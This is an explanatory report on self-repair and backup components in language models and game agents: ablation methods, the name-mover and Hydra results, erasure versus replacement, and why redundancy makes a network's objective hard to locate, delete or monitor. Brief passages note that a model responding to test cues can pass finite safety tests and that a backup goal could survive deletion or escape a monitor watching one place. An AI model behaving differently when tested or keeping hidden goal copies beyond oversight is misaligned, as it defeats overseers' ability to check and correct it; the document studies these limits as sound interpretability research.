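# Self-repair and backup circuits as obstacles to locating a neural network's objective

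## What would it mean to find a network's objective, and why do backups matter?

Self-repair is the tendency of a trained neural network to compensate, partly or wholly, for the loss of one of its parts. Researchers came across it while studying what each part of a language model does. When they disabled a part that seemed important, the output changed less than they expected because later parts of the network behaved differently. A backup is a part that affects the output little while another part is working, but more once that part is disabled.

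The search for a network's objective belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes the field's aim as understanding a network's mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to control it. One of the more ambitious possibilities is that this knowledge would reveal the network's objective, meaning whatever inside the network determines what it steers towards. Researchers who could locate the objective could read it, monitor it and perhaps change it. Backups make it harder to locate, because removing a component that carries a goal and drives the network's behaviour may leave that behaviour largely unchanged.

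### Why behaviour leaves the objective open

A neural network's machinery comes from a training process that developers set up, not from code they write by hand. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, training favours any machinery that earns the reward, and agents with quite different goals can earn it equally well. The usual example is CoinRun, a simple platform game. During training, the coin was at the end of the level. When experimenters moved it, the agent ignored it and ran to the end anyway. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) formalises this ambiguity as the training-compatible goal set, which contains every reward function for which the trained agent's action is the best available in each state it visited during training. For CoinRun, the set includes rewards for reaching the coin and rewards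 for reaching the end of the level.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) collected further cases in *Goal Misgeneralization*. In one, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order by following an expert bot that knew the order. When paired with a bot that took the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that one too and kept losing reward, although its training had only rewarded the correct order. It could still move skilfully through a world full of obstacles. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a purely behavioural method to distinguish this kind of failure from a general loss of competence in a small grid world. The method classes an agent that reliably heads for the wrong square as goal-directed, and one that flounders as not goal-directed.

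More data from the same setting may not help. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, consider an agent that picks whatever its internal model of the world predicts will score best. Their example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments. They construct two world models that agree on every outcome an observer could record under either treatment, but disagree once patients also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Under one model, the expected scores are then 0.2 for the first treatment and 0.8 for the second. Under the other, they are 0.8 and 0.4. Even though the observer knows the system's goal and is unsure only of its beliefs, unlimited records from the original setting would not show which treatment the system would now prefer. In other cases, the same mathematics lets the observer rule out some decisions.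 Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, reaches a related result for safety testing. If a model can respond to cues that it is being tested, good behaviour on a finite set of tests can only narrow its objective down to a class of candidates.

This makes it appealing to look inside the network, and Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) give that reason in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* for examining the internals of an agent that turned out to hold its goal in redundant form. However, Shah and colleagues define a goal as any task that the behaviour can be viewed as solving, whether or not the agent represents it internally. An agent can therefore have a goal in their sense without there being any one thing inside it to find.

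### The parts of a network

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, its activations, combines them using weights fixed by training, and passes new numbers on. Most evidence on self-repair comes from transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. This vector starts the residual stream, a running sum that each layer reads from and adds its output to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the stream to a communication channel. The stream carries all information between layers but does no processing itself, and what one layer adds stays there unless a later layer deletes it.

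Attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers both write to the stream. Attention heads move information between positions in the text. For example, a head working on the last word of a sentence can bring over information about a name near the beginning. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and each adds its own result to the stream. MLP layers work on one position at a time and consist of many simple units called neurons. Game-playing agents often use convolutional networks instead, where a natural unit is the channel, a grid of activations laid out like a coarse map of the screen. In this report, a component is any part whose output an experimenter can change separately, such as a head, layer, neuron or channel. A circuit is a set of connected components that together produce a particular behaviour.

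At the end of the calculation the language model gives every possible next token a score, its logit, and a last step turns the scores into probabilities. Because the stream is a sum, the logit is very nearly a sum too. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, write it, in effect, as

logit = w·C₁ + w·C₂ + … + w·Cₙ + b

where Cᵢ is the vector that component i added to the stream, w is the set of weights that reads off the score of the token in question, and b is a leftover constant. Each term is one component's own contribution to the score. The qualification "very nearly" is there because the model first divides the stream by a factor proportional to its overall size. With that factor held fixed the sum is exact; in a real run, removing a component also shifts the factor.

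### Ablation and patching

To learn what a component does, experimenters interfere with it and watch the network's output. Ablation replaces the component's output with something that should carry no useful information about the input. Zero ablation uses zeros. Mean ablation uses the component's average output. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), for instance, computes this average over 20,000 samples, separately for each position in the text. Resample ablation uses the component's output on some other input.

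These ablation methods are not interchangeable. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that zero has no special meaning for an activation, so the mean is a slightly more principled choice. They also note that activations taken from a real input tend to keep the network closer to its ordinary range. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, add that the methods remove different amounts of the component's signal, depending on the data, and that the experimenter usually does not control how much is removed.

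Activation patching uses the same operation as resample ablation, but with a carefully chosen second input. Heimersheim and Nanda's example is a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum sentence while replacing one component's activation with the saved Louvre value. If the logit for "Paris" rises and the logit for "Rome" falls, that component carries information about the landmark. Both sentences are in English and concern a location, so the patch doesn't change that information.

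The direction of copying determines what the experiment tests. Copying a Louvre activation into the Colosseum run tests whether the component's normal activity is necessary for "Rome", while copying a Colosseum activation into the Louvre run tests whether it is sufficient to bring "Rome" back. A component can pass either test and fail the other.

### Direct and total effect

When an experimenter changes a component, its contribution to the sum changes, and later components, which read from the altered stream, may respond. The direct effect is the change in output when every other component is held at its value from the undisturbed run. The total effect is the change in output when later components are free to respond. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) takes both definitions from the statistical theory of causation. Its title refers to later attention layers that contribute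 more after an earlier one is removed.

Rushing and Nanda give an example in which an attention head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token. Resample ablation reduces that contribution to about zero, so the direct effect is −0.5, but the logit falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is the total effect minus the direct effect, −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The table shows one way these figures could arise; all rows except the ablated head's are invented for illustration.

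| Contribution to the logit | Intact network | Head ablated |
|---|---|---|
| The ablated head | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| A later attention head | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| A later MLP layer | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Everything else | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Logit | 2.0 | 1.8 |

Here the later head does more than before, and the MLP layer, which had been cancelling part of the signal, cancels less.

Both figures for the head's importance, 0.5 and 0.2, are correct. The head contributed 0.5 in the actual run, while 0.2 is the effect of removing it. The effect of removal can also be the larger of the two. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers have almost no direct effect on the logits but a large total effect, because so much later processing builds on them. A single number for a component's importance therefore can't capture both effects.

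Nearly all of these measurements concern next-token scores, and raising a token's score does not make a component a goal. There is less evidence about goals, and it comes mainly from small game-playing agents.

### Three claims in one sentence

Suppose a research team announces that some internal activity is the network's objective. The sentence contains three claims, which need different evidence.

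One claim is that the network's activity encodes a goal, meaning that it differs systematically depending on what the system is steering towards. Researchers often test this with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property off the activations. A successful probe establishes a correlation but, as Sharkey and colleagues warn, does not establish that the network uses the information.

The influence claim is that the activity affects what the system does. Philosophical work on representation makes the same distinction. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses an information criterion, which requires a pattern of activations to bear information about a property, and a use criterion, which requires the system to use that information to perform its task. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adds that a representation must be capable of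 being wrong. In its example, a network compares two faces, and setting the internal variable for "same expression" to the false value should make the output wrong in the matching way. This kind of test is more informative than damaging a component and seeing performance drop, because the damage may have broken something of general use. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, built circuits from heads and MLP layers and found that ablating the circuit for one task hurt accuracy about as much as ablating the circuit for a different task.

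Steering a network by pushing its activations along some direction shows what that direction can make the network do. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) argues that this may differ from what the network does by itself, and recommends comparing the result with that of patching the whole activation state at the same place.

The exclusivity claim is that nothing else would steer the behaviour if this activity changed or stopped. Evidence that the activity encodes the objective and influences behaviour in the undisturbed network cannot establish this, because the claim is about what would happen if the network were disturbed.

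A recent study of a coding model shows that components can encode a goal, influence behavior and even be sufficient for the task without being necessary. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, gave the 64-layer model Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct lists of two to four small programming tasks and searched for activity that determines which task it will code next. They identified 122 attention heads. To test encoding, they fed the heads' combined output into a separate run of the model and asked what operation was under way; three tokens before the code began, more than 90% of the answers matched at least part of what followed. To test influence, they transplanted activity from that same point into a program in another language, and the model carried out the transplanted task there about 87% of the time. When they hid the task description from all the other heads in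 the upper layers, the model largely kept its ability, so the 122 heads were sufficient. But the model also coped when they hid the description from only those 122. Performance dropped sharply only after they hid it from a broader set of 250 heads.

Sen Sharma and colleagues conclude that other heads can pass the same information along redundant routes. Their "goal" is the next item on a written list, which the model appears to reread from the prompt, so a second route may be easy to find while the list is still there. Their result doesn't settle whether an objective trained into the weights would have as many routes. Still, exclusivity failed for the set of heads they first identified, even though they had good evidence for encoding and influence.

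### What redundancy puts at risk

Redundancy does little harm to the encoding claim, since a second copy of a goal does not make the first less informative. It is a bigger problem for exclusivity, and how much that matters depends on what the finding is for. Predicting the system on familiar inputs does not require exclusivity, as long as the located activity keeps doing its job, but deleting a goal or relying on a monitor that watches one place does. If the backup is a copy of the same goal, deleting the original achieves nothing, and retargeting (editing the representation so that the agent pursues a different target) may leave the copy still promoting the old target. If the backup is a different goal, removing the first lets an objective that nobody has examined take control.

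Redundancy can also hide evidence of a component's influence. Heimersheim and Nanda compare backups to an OR gate, which is on if either of its two inputs is on. When both inputs are on, switching off one doesn't change the output, so an experimenter who ablates components one at a time could conclude that neither matters. Something similar happens in GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads, eight of which earlier work had documented as backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked heads by the damage from ablating each one alone and checked how well the ranking separated those eight from the rest. It scored 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

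Heimersheim and Nanda note that backups usually restore only part of what the main component, the one active in the intact network, contributed. Removing the main component therefore tends to have a visible effect, though a smaller one than its real contribution would suggest. The backup is harder to detect, because while the main component works there may be almost nothing for an ablation to remove.

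## What happens when an important component is removed?

Researchers first documented backup heads while studying how a small language model completes one kind of sentence. They removed the three attention heads that seemed to supply the answer, and the model still gave it. Later studies tested other tasks, other components and larger models, and measured how much of the lost contribution the model recovers.

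### Three heads that copy a name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small performs indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". They generated sentences like this from 15 templates, using random names, places and objects. For each sentence they measured the model's margin, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. Over 100,000 sentences the margin averaged 3.56, and the correct name scored higher 99.3% of the time. A margin of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

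The circuit rules out the name that appears twice. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) carry that information to the last word of the prompt, where it turns the attention of the name mover heads away from John. The name movers attend to the remaining name and copy it into the residual stream, which raises its logit. The circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

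To find the name movers, Wang and colleagues changed one head's direct contribution to the output at a time while holding the other heads fixed. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head, both counted from zero) gave the correct name by far the most support. Two others, 10.7 and 11.10, strongly lowered the score of the name they attended to. To test whether the three name movers copy names in general, the researchers simulated each head attending fully to a name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

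There was therefore good evidence that these three heads carried the answer and influenced the output. Wang and colleagues then ablated all three at once, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences that used the same template but three unrelated names. This kept the grammar and removed the identity of the answer. The margin fell by only 5%.

When they repeated their search in the damaged network, other heads had become the main direct contributors. They kept the eight that belonged to no other class and changed the margin by more than 2%, a cut-off they call arbitrary, and named them backup name movers. In the intact network, only four of the eight attend and write much as the name movers do. Two others attend equally to both names and copy both, and the last two attend mainly to John, one to each mention. Of the two heads that had been lowering the margin, one now lowered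 it less and the other, 10.7, began to raise it.

The backups also exposed a weakness in the usual way of checking a circuit, which is to ablate everything outside it and see whether the rest still performs the task. The full 26-head circuit came within 0.46 of the intact model's margin. A simpler circuit, without the backups or the two opposing heads, came within 0.1, so it looked better on this test. It failed a second test, in which Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, and the whole model kept far more of its margin. Even the full circuit was incomplete by this second test. A search for the worst cases found sets of heads whose removal left the circuit and the model up to 3.09 apart, or 87% of the original margin.

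### Where the lost margin comes back from

*Conditional Co-Ablation* repeats the removal and tracks what each group of heads contributes before and after it. The experimenters changed the original set-up by setting the three heads' outputs to zero instead of to an average, and by using a single sentence template with 96 prompts in each of four runs. The margin fell from 2.57 to 2.29, a loss of only 11%. The correct name went from about 13 times as probable as the other name to about 10 times.

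| Direct contribution to the margin | Intact network | Three name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0.00 | −2.52 |
| Eight backup name movers | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.16 |
| Everything else (by subtraction) | 0.26 | 0.22 | −0.04 |
| Margin | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

*Rounding causes small mismatches in the sums.*

The three name movers contributed almost as much as the entire margin, and the network recovered nearly all of that contribution when they were removed. The eight named backups account for only about half of the recovery. The rest came from heads that nobody had labelled as backups, including the two that had been opposing the answer. A researcher who looked only for heads that take over the name movers' job would miss much of the recovery.

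The table also shows that the backups were already contributing 0.57 before anything was removed, though this was less than the name movers contributed. Head 10.6 is typical of the weaker backups. In the intact network it attends strongly to the correct name but adds only 0.07 to the margin, and after the removal it adds 0.21. The size of the backups' output also grew gradually, by 3%, 8% and 15% as the experimenters removed one, two and then three name movers, while that of randomly chosen heads barely changed.

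To check that the backups' response sustains the behaviour, the experimenters removed the name movers and held the eight backups at their outputs from the intact network. The margin fell by a further 0.57, about half of the 1.11 by which the backups' direct contribution had risen. The drop may be smaller than the rise because other heads respond when the backups cannot.

These experiments show that other heads contribute more after the name movers are removed and that this keeps the margin up, but not that the network detects a fault and switches something on. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the apparent repair is the release of a fixed opposition already active in the intact network. This pattern fits seven of the ten heads their intervention could reach in this circuit.

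### Removing whole layers: the Hydra effect

The evidence from indirect object identification covers one narrow task in a small model. McGrath and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using a different task, factual recall. Each of their 1,209 prompts gave a subject and a relation for the model to complete, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", where the correct answer is "baseball".

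They ablated one whole attention or MLP layer at a time, at the last position in the prompt. They replaced the layer's activations with those from each of 15 other prompts and averaged the results, because single replacements were noisy. They measured the logit of the token that the intact model ranked first, relative to the average logit over the whole vocabulary.

*The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations* reports that, for most prompts and layers, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than its direct effect, which is the layer's own contribution to the logit. The two measures also correlated poorly. This was unexpected because removing a layer may also break later layers that depend on it, which should make the total effect at least as large as the direct effect. Something later in the network had to be offsetting the loss.

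To locate it, they compared each later layer's direct effect in two runs, one intact and one with the ablation. The difference is that layer's response. Adding up the responses gives the compensation:

compensation = sum over later layers of (direct effect after ablation − direct effect before)

The sum covers attention and MLP layers. When an attention layer is ablated, the sum includes the MLP in the same layer, which runs afterwards. For the invented figures in the earlier table, the sum is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3.

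In one example, McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then contributed substantially more. The other attention layers hardly changed. Many of the later MLP layers, which had been lowering the favoured token's logit, lowered it less. The increase in layer 20's contribution is called the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. McGrath and colleagues concede that the name slightly overstates the effect, since sometimes only one layer compensates and the output still suffers on average.

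Over the full set of prompts, compensation was most regular in the later middle of the network. At layer 23 of 32, the layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in compensation. On prompts where the layer had contributed more, later layers compensated more, in a nearly fixed proportion. The 92% measures how consistent that proportion was, not how much of the loss was restored. If later layers always restored exactly a tenth of the loss, the direct effect would explain 100% of the variance.

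The slope of the relation shows how much of the ablated layer's direct contribution the network restored. It was below one at every layer past the thirteenth, so the repair was incomplete. McGrath and colleagues estimated that the network restored roughly 70% in the middle layers, where the effect was strongest. Ablating one of those layers would therefore show only about 30% of its direct contribution.

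The 92% figure is also weaker evidence for standby attention layers than it may seem, because the balance between the two kinds of response shifts with depth. Changes in later attention contribute considerably more after ablations in early layers than after ablations in deeper ones. By layer 23, almost all of the response comes from MLP layers cancelling less. The most predictable compensation in the study is therefore mostly reduced erasure, with little of the Hydra effect.

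An attention layer contains many heads, so measurements of whole layers cannot show whether the contribution of just one head in layer 20 grew or those of several did. McGrath and colleagues also left open whether the later layer restores only the final score or also the intermediate information that the ablated layer would have supplied to other components. They suggested ablating several components together to find out. This matters in searching for an objective because a goal representation presumably works by supplying information to the components that select an action, and a network could recover its score for one output without recovering that information.

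### Single heads in ordinary text

Both studies used prompts chosen to exercise one ability, and the second removed very large pieces of the model. Either choice might have produced an effect that is otherwise rare. Rushing and Nanda tested this by ablating individual heads on ordinary text. For Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, they used a million tokens from The Pile, its training dataset. They ran similar tests on other sizes of Pythia and on models from the GPT-2 and Llama families.

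For each head and each token, they recorded the head's direct effect on the logit of the correct next token. They then resample-ablated the head and calculated self-repair by subtracting the change in the head's direct effect from the change in the logit.

The result can also be negative. If the removed head had been raising the correct token's logit, a negative result means that later components did worse without it. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage and do not count it as repair. If the head had been lowering that logit, the signs reverse, because removing the head should raise the logit and repair lowers it again.

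Averages over all tokens can be misleading because a typical head has a sizeable direct effect on only a few of them. Rushing and Nanda also looked at the 2% of tokens on which each head's direct effect was greatest. On those tokens, they found self-repair after the removal of many later-layer heads across the models they tested. Self-repair therefore does not depend on carefully built sentences or on the removal of a whole layer.

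Self-repair appeared even for heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B. That model runs its attention and MLP layers in parallel, so ablating a last-layer head cannot affect any other head or MLP. It can only change how the final LayerNorm rescales the residual stream. Some of the measured self-repair therefore happens without another component taking over the ablated head's work.

On average the repair was partial, so ablating a repaired head still caused a small but noticeable drop in the logit. But when Rushing and Nanda plotted four heads of a smaller Pythia model on 5,000 tokens each, the amount of repair for the same head varied widely from token to token. One of the four, L20H14, often had a large direct effect, but that effect had no clear relation to what happened when they removed the head. On some tokens the compensation was larger than the original contribution, so the model gave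 the correct token a higher score without the head.

For this reason they give no overall percentage comparable to the 70% in the Chinchilla study. They say their data would immediately contradict a rule such as "late heads are 70% repaired." Percentages also become unreliable when the direct effect is small. If a head contributes 0.01 to a logit and the rest of the network shifts by 0.1, the repair is 1,000%, and a few such cases can distort an average.

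Self-repair is not universal. Rushing and Nanda informally observed that it does not seem to occur for two common kinds of head, those that attend to the previous token and those that continue a sequence from earlier in the text. They also found that GPT-2 small's backup name movers sometimes move names in ordinary text while the rest of the network is intact. "Backup" therefore describes these heads' role on one task, and they may have a primary role on other inputs.

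Rushing and Nanda point out that someone mapping a circuit only needs to know whether a component matters, and that a few components usually matter far more than the rest. Researchers may still identify those components even if self-repair hides a large fraction of their measured effect. They are more likely to miss borderline components, or components tested on inputs where the repair is complete.

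### Scores are not goals

Rushing and Nanda say their work is strongly limited because it covers only direct effects on the next token's logit. The other two studies have a similar limit, since they also judge repair by the scores of possible next tokens. Many components affect the output mostly through other components. The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small, for example, matter because they redirect the name movers' attention. If one of these heads failed and another restored the redirection, a method that starts from the lost direct effect could miss the repair, because the failed head had little direct effect in the first place.

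A component that encodes a goal may well be of this kind, since it could determine which of many later computations run without itself favouring any particular output. To learn whether a goal has a backup, an experimenter would have to remove the goal representation and see whether the agent still pursues the same target, over many steps and in situations where different targets call for different actions. None of the three studies did this. Their models completed sentences, recalled facts and predicted ordinary text, one token at a time. The results show that compensation is common enough in language models to consider when interpreting an ablation. The studies did not measure how often an objective has a second copy, or whether a different objective might take over if the first were removed.

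### Less repair in larger models?

The later paper *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) compares how completely models of different sizes repair themselves. It uses the task with Mary and John and six Pythia models with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, which are easier to compare because they all learned from the same text in the same order. In each model, the researchers identified heads that find the correct name and copy it, then set more and more of them to zero.

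Gupta and colleagues compared the models at the point where the removed heads had together contributed 0.5 to the margin, estimating the values between neighbouring measurements. Heads contribute different amounts, so removing the same number from each model would not have been a fair test. In the smallest model, the rest of the network added back about 0.55, leaving the margin slightly higher than before the removal. In the largest, it added back only about a quarter of the 0.5, leaving a loss of about 0.38. A second family of models, OPT, showed the same trend.

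When the ten strongest name-copying heads were removed from GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, the network made up 0.97 of the lost margin. The remaining heads and the MLP layers supplied 0.51 of that by contributing more. As in GPT-2 small, heads that had been suppressing the answer also supplied a large part of the repair, 0.32, by suppressing it less. The final rescaling accounts for most of the remainder.

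If the trend holds generally, ablation should be a more reliable guide in large models than the early work on GPT-2 small suggested, but one task is a narrow basis for that conclusion. The Chinchilla model, which has 7 billion parameters and so sits towards the upper end of the Pythia range, restored about 70% of what was lost when a middle layer was removed. That study used factual prompts, removed whole layers and tracked a single token's logit instead of a margin between two names, so the two studies' figures do not directly contradict each other. They do show that the amount of repair depends on more than model size. The largest model in either study has 12 billion parameters, which is far smaller than today's leading systems.

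The net response to damage shrinks as models get larger, but it combines helpful and harmful changes that cancel. To check this, Gupta and colleagues picked out heads that responded to the damage and held them at their original outputs. This made the margin worse in every model, including the largest. Individual heads can therefore take over part of the removed component's work even when a large model shows little net repair.

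## What produces the compensation, and why would training create it?

When the output survives the loss of a component, something later in the network has made up the difference. The later part may have stopped cancelling what the lost component used to write, or it may have supplied a substitute. McGrath and colleagues use a toy network to show how easily an experimenter could confuse the two. It has an input u, an output y and two components, x and f:

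y = x + f(x, u)

In the intact network, component x copies the input u, so x = u. A later component, f, can read both x and u. An experimenter sets x to zero and finds that the output y does not change. Which f would give that result?

One solution is erasure, f = −x, where the later component always cancels the earlier one. Another is replacement, where f = 0 when x = u and f = u otherwise. McGrath and colleagues use "self-repair" only for replacement, but later work uses it for any response that offsets a loss.

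| | x | f | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure, intact | u | −u | 0 |
| Erasure, x ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Replacement, intact | u | 0 | u |
| Replacement, x ablated | 0 | u | u |

Ablating x produces identical measurements in the two networks. The direct effect is −u, the contribution of f rises by u, and the total effect is zero. The formulas for self-repair and compensation in the previous section use only these differences, so they give the same figure for erasure and replacement. The networks differ in what f contributed before ablation, which was −u under erasure and zero under replacement. Both before and after ablation, the output carried the input under replacement but not under erasure.

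If x held a goal, that goal would have had no net influence on behaviour in the erasure network, even before the ablation. It would have influenced behaviour in the replacement network, where another component could take over from it. Real networks combine erasure and replacement. In GPT-2 small, for example, backup heads contributed more after an ablation and opposing heads opposed less.

### Components that cancel earlier work

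Two heads in GPT-2 small lower the score of the correct name in the task with Mary and John. Callum McDougall and colleagues explained one of them, head 10.7, in 2023. As Ahmad and colleagues summarise the finding, this head suppresses whatever token the model is currently predicting, which is called copy suppression. The name movers in layer 9 write "Mary" into the residual stream, and head 10.7, a layer later, reads that prediction and lowers the score of "Mary". When an experimenter removes the name movers, the stream contains less of that prediction, so head 10.7 suppresses "Mary" less and the score regains part of what it lost, without the network needing to detect that a component has failed.

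Rushing and Nanda attribute only part of the backup behaviour on this task to copy suppression. Copy suppression does not explain why the backup name movers write more of the correct name. It also does not fully explain the change in head 10.7. The end of suppression should only bring the head's contribution up to zero, but Wang and colleagues found that it began to raise the margin after the ablation.

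Single neurons in MLP layers can behave similarly. In an example from Rushing and Nanda, an early component adds x to a logit, and a later neuron responds by adding −0.7x, which leaves 0.3x. Removing the early component also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3x, and the other 0.7x counts as self-repair. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure, and they count it only where the later neuron responds to the earlier component. If both instead respond to some third component, removing one leaves the other's contribution unchanged.

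Researchers looked for anti-erasure by ablating head L10H11 of Pythia-160M, which comes just before the last MLP layer. They took the 2% of tokens on which that layer repaired the most and found the neuron that contributed most to the repair on each one. Typically, this neuron had been lowering the correct token's logit and lowered it less after the ablation. The layer as a whole usually raised that logit, so measuring only the whole layer would have missed the neuron's opposing effect.

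A few neurons can provide a large share of the compensation. After the ablation of head L30H8 in Llama-7B, the strongest of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP layer compensated for at least a tenth of the head's direct effect on more than 40% of the tokens examined. But Rushing and Nanda did not find a fixed group of repair neurons. In Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of the tokens. They also suspect that about 40% of the neurons in the final layer shift by small amounts that mostly cancel out, which would make the strongest few only part of the response.

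McGrath and colleagues point out that components that erase other components' output may have no clear meaning in terms of the input text, because they respond to the model's own intermediate results. An eraser that acted on a goal representation would likewise respond to an intermediate result, weakening what the goal component wrote without holding any goal itself. Removing the goal component would then do less damage than its direct effect suggests, even with no second copy of the goal.

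### Rescaling by LayerNorm

As the last-layer heads of Pythia-1B showed, some repair involves no other head or neuron, only the final LayerNorm, which divides the residual stream by a factor S proportional to its size. Rushing and Nanda work out what happens to a head in the last layer when only this step comes after it. If S is the factor before the ablation and S′ the factor afterwards, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

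Suppose the original logit is 10, the ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Rescaling adds 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 to the original logit and increases the removed effect to 1.02 × 0.5 = 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. The 2% change in scale offsets more than a third of the head's contribution because it applies to the whole logit, while the ablation removed only a small part of it.

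This counts as repair only if S shrinks. Rushing and Nanda suggest that it does because a head that strongly favours the correct token often writes in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing its output makes the stream shorter. They checked this on a last-layer head in Pythia-160M, using the 2% of tokens where it had the largest direct effect. S fell on 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation. For another head in the same layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token.

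Across several models and many layers, rescaling compensated for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Rushing and Nanda got this figure by computing a percentage for each token and capping it between 0 and 100%. They treat it as a rough sign that rescaling matters. Elsewhere they describe the 30% as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity, so the figure is not very reliable.

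Apart from the small constant b, rescaling multiplies every logit by the same positive number, so it does not change their order. If removing a goal component makes an agent with this kind of output layer favour a different action, rescaling alone will not restore the original choice.

Changes in the scaling factors also fail to explain the backup name movers. When *Conditional Co-Ablation* held these factors at their intact values and repeated the measurements, the eight backups still showed about 80% of the increase in importance that followed the removal of the name movers.

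### Released opposition or recruited backups?

Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism. Ahmad and colleagues argue that it has one, the release of an opposition already active in the intact network.

To test the idea, they had to weaken a component gradually. In their main task, a model judges whether a factual statement is true or false. Each statement has a partner that differs only in the fact it asserts, so one is true and the other false. In each of the four models they used, which had 7 to 9 billion parameters, one or two MLP neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. They call these neurons the core.

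They describe every change to a core neuron by a dose, λ:

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

Here v is the value the experimenter gives the neuron, m is the midpoint between its values on the two statements, and Δ is its value on the partner minus its value on the original. Suppose the neuron has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on the false partner, so that m = 2 and Δ = −2. Leaving it at 3 gives λ = +1, the intact network. Setting it to 2 gives λ = 0, where its signal points toward neither verdict. Setting it to 1 gives λ = −1, a full swap. Setting it to 0, as zero ablation does, gives λ = −2, which would reverse the neuron's signal at twice its natural strength rather than remove it. Mean ablation gives λ near 0 on average if the data are balanced, but λ varies between pairs and reached a magnitude of 5.1 on some of them.

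Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much later parts of the network contributed to the correct verdict at each dose. For most of them the results fell close to a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

E is the part's contribution to the margin between the right and wrong verdicts. The constant "own" is that contribution when the core's signal is neutral, and it reflects information that arrives by other routes. The slope γ gives the strength and direction of the part's response to the core. If γ is positive, the part passes the core's signal on and is called a relay. If γ is negative, the part works against the signal and is called a counterweight.

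One counterweight is a neuron in layer 38 of Gemma-2-9B. Averaged over true and false statements, its own term is about −0.22 and its slope about −0.73. The law therefore predicts a contribution of −0.95 in the intact network, −0.22 when the core is neutral and +0.51 after a full swap. The measured values were about −1.1 in the intact network and +0.5 after the full swap. The neuron works the same way throughout. It opposes the core, so it supports the correct verdict after the swap, when the core pushes towards the wrong one. Rescaling could not have produced this change of sign, because it multiplies the contribution by a positive factor. In the three neurons that Ahmad and colleagues checked in detail, rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response.

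This could also explain the behavior of head 10.7. If the head receives some information about the correct name by another route, its own term may be positive, and its contribution would rise above zero once the name movers stop contributing. On prompts where an ablation overshoots the neutral dose, the head could also be opposing a reversed signal.

Ahmad and colleagues studied 81 directions downstream of the core, most of them single neurons, which they chose because they promote or suppress tokens related to truth or falsehood. Of these, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, with 52 acting as counterweights and 16 as relays. A different selection could give a different ratio. Slopes tended to be steeper where the network's fixed weights aligned a direction more closely with what the core writes, which suggests that the coupling comes from the trained network rather than the intervention.

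The law holds only for doses between −1 and +1, the range that the neuron's natural values span. Beyond a full swap, the response levels off and the line overpredicts it. Within the range, lines fitted at three doses explained 65% to 91% of the variance at two doses left out of the fit, depending on the model. A curve through the same three doses predicted the results at those two doses better. The data support a smooth, roughly proportional response but don't show that it is exactly linear.

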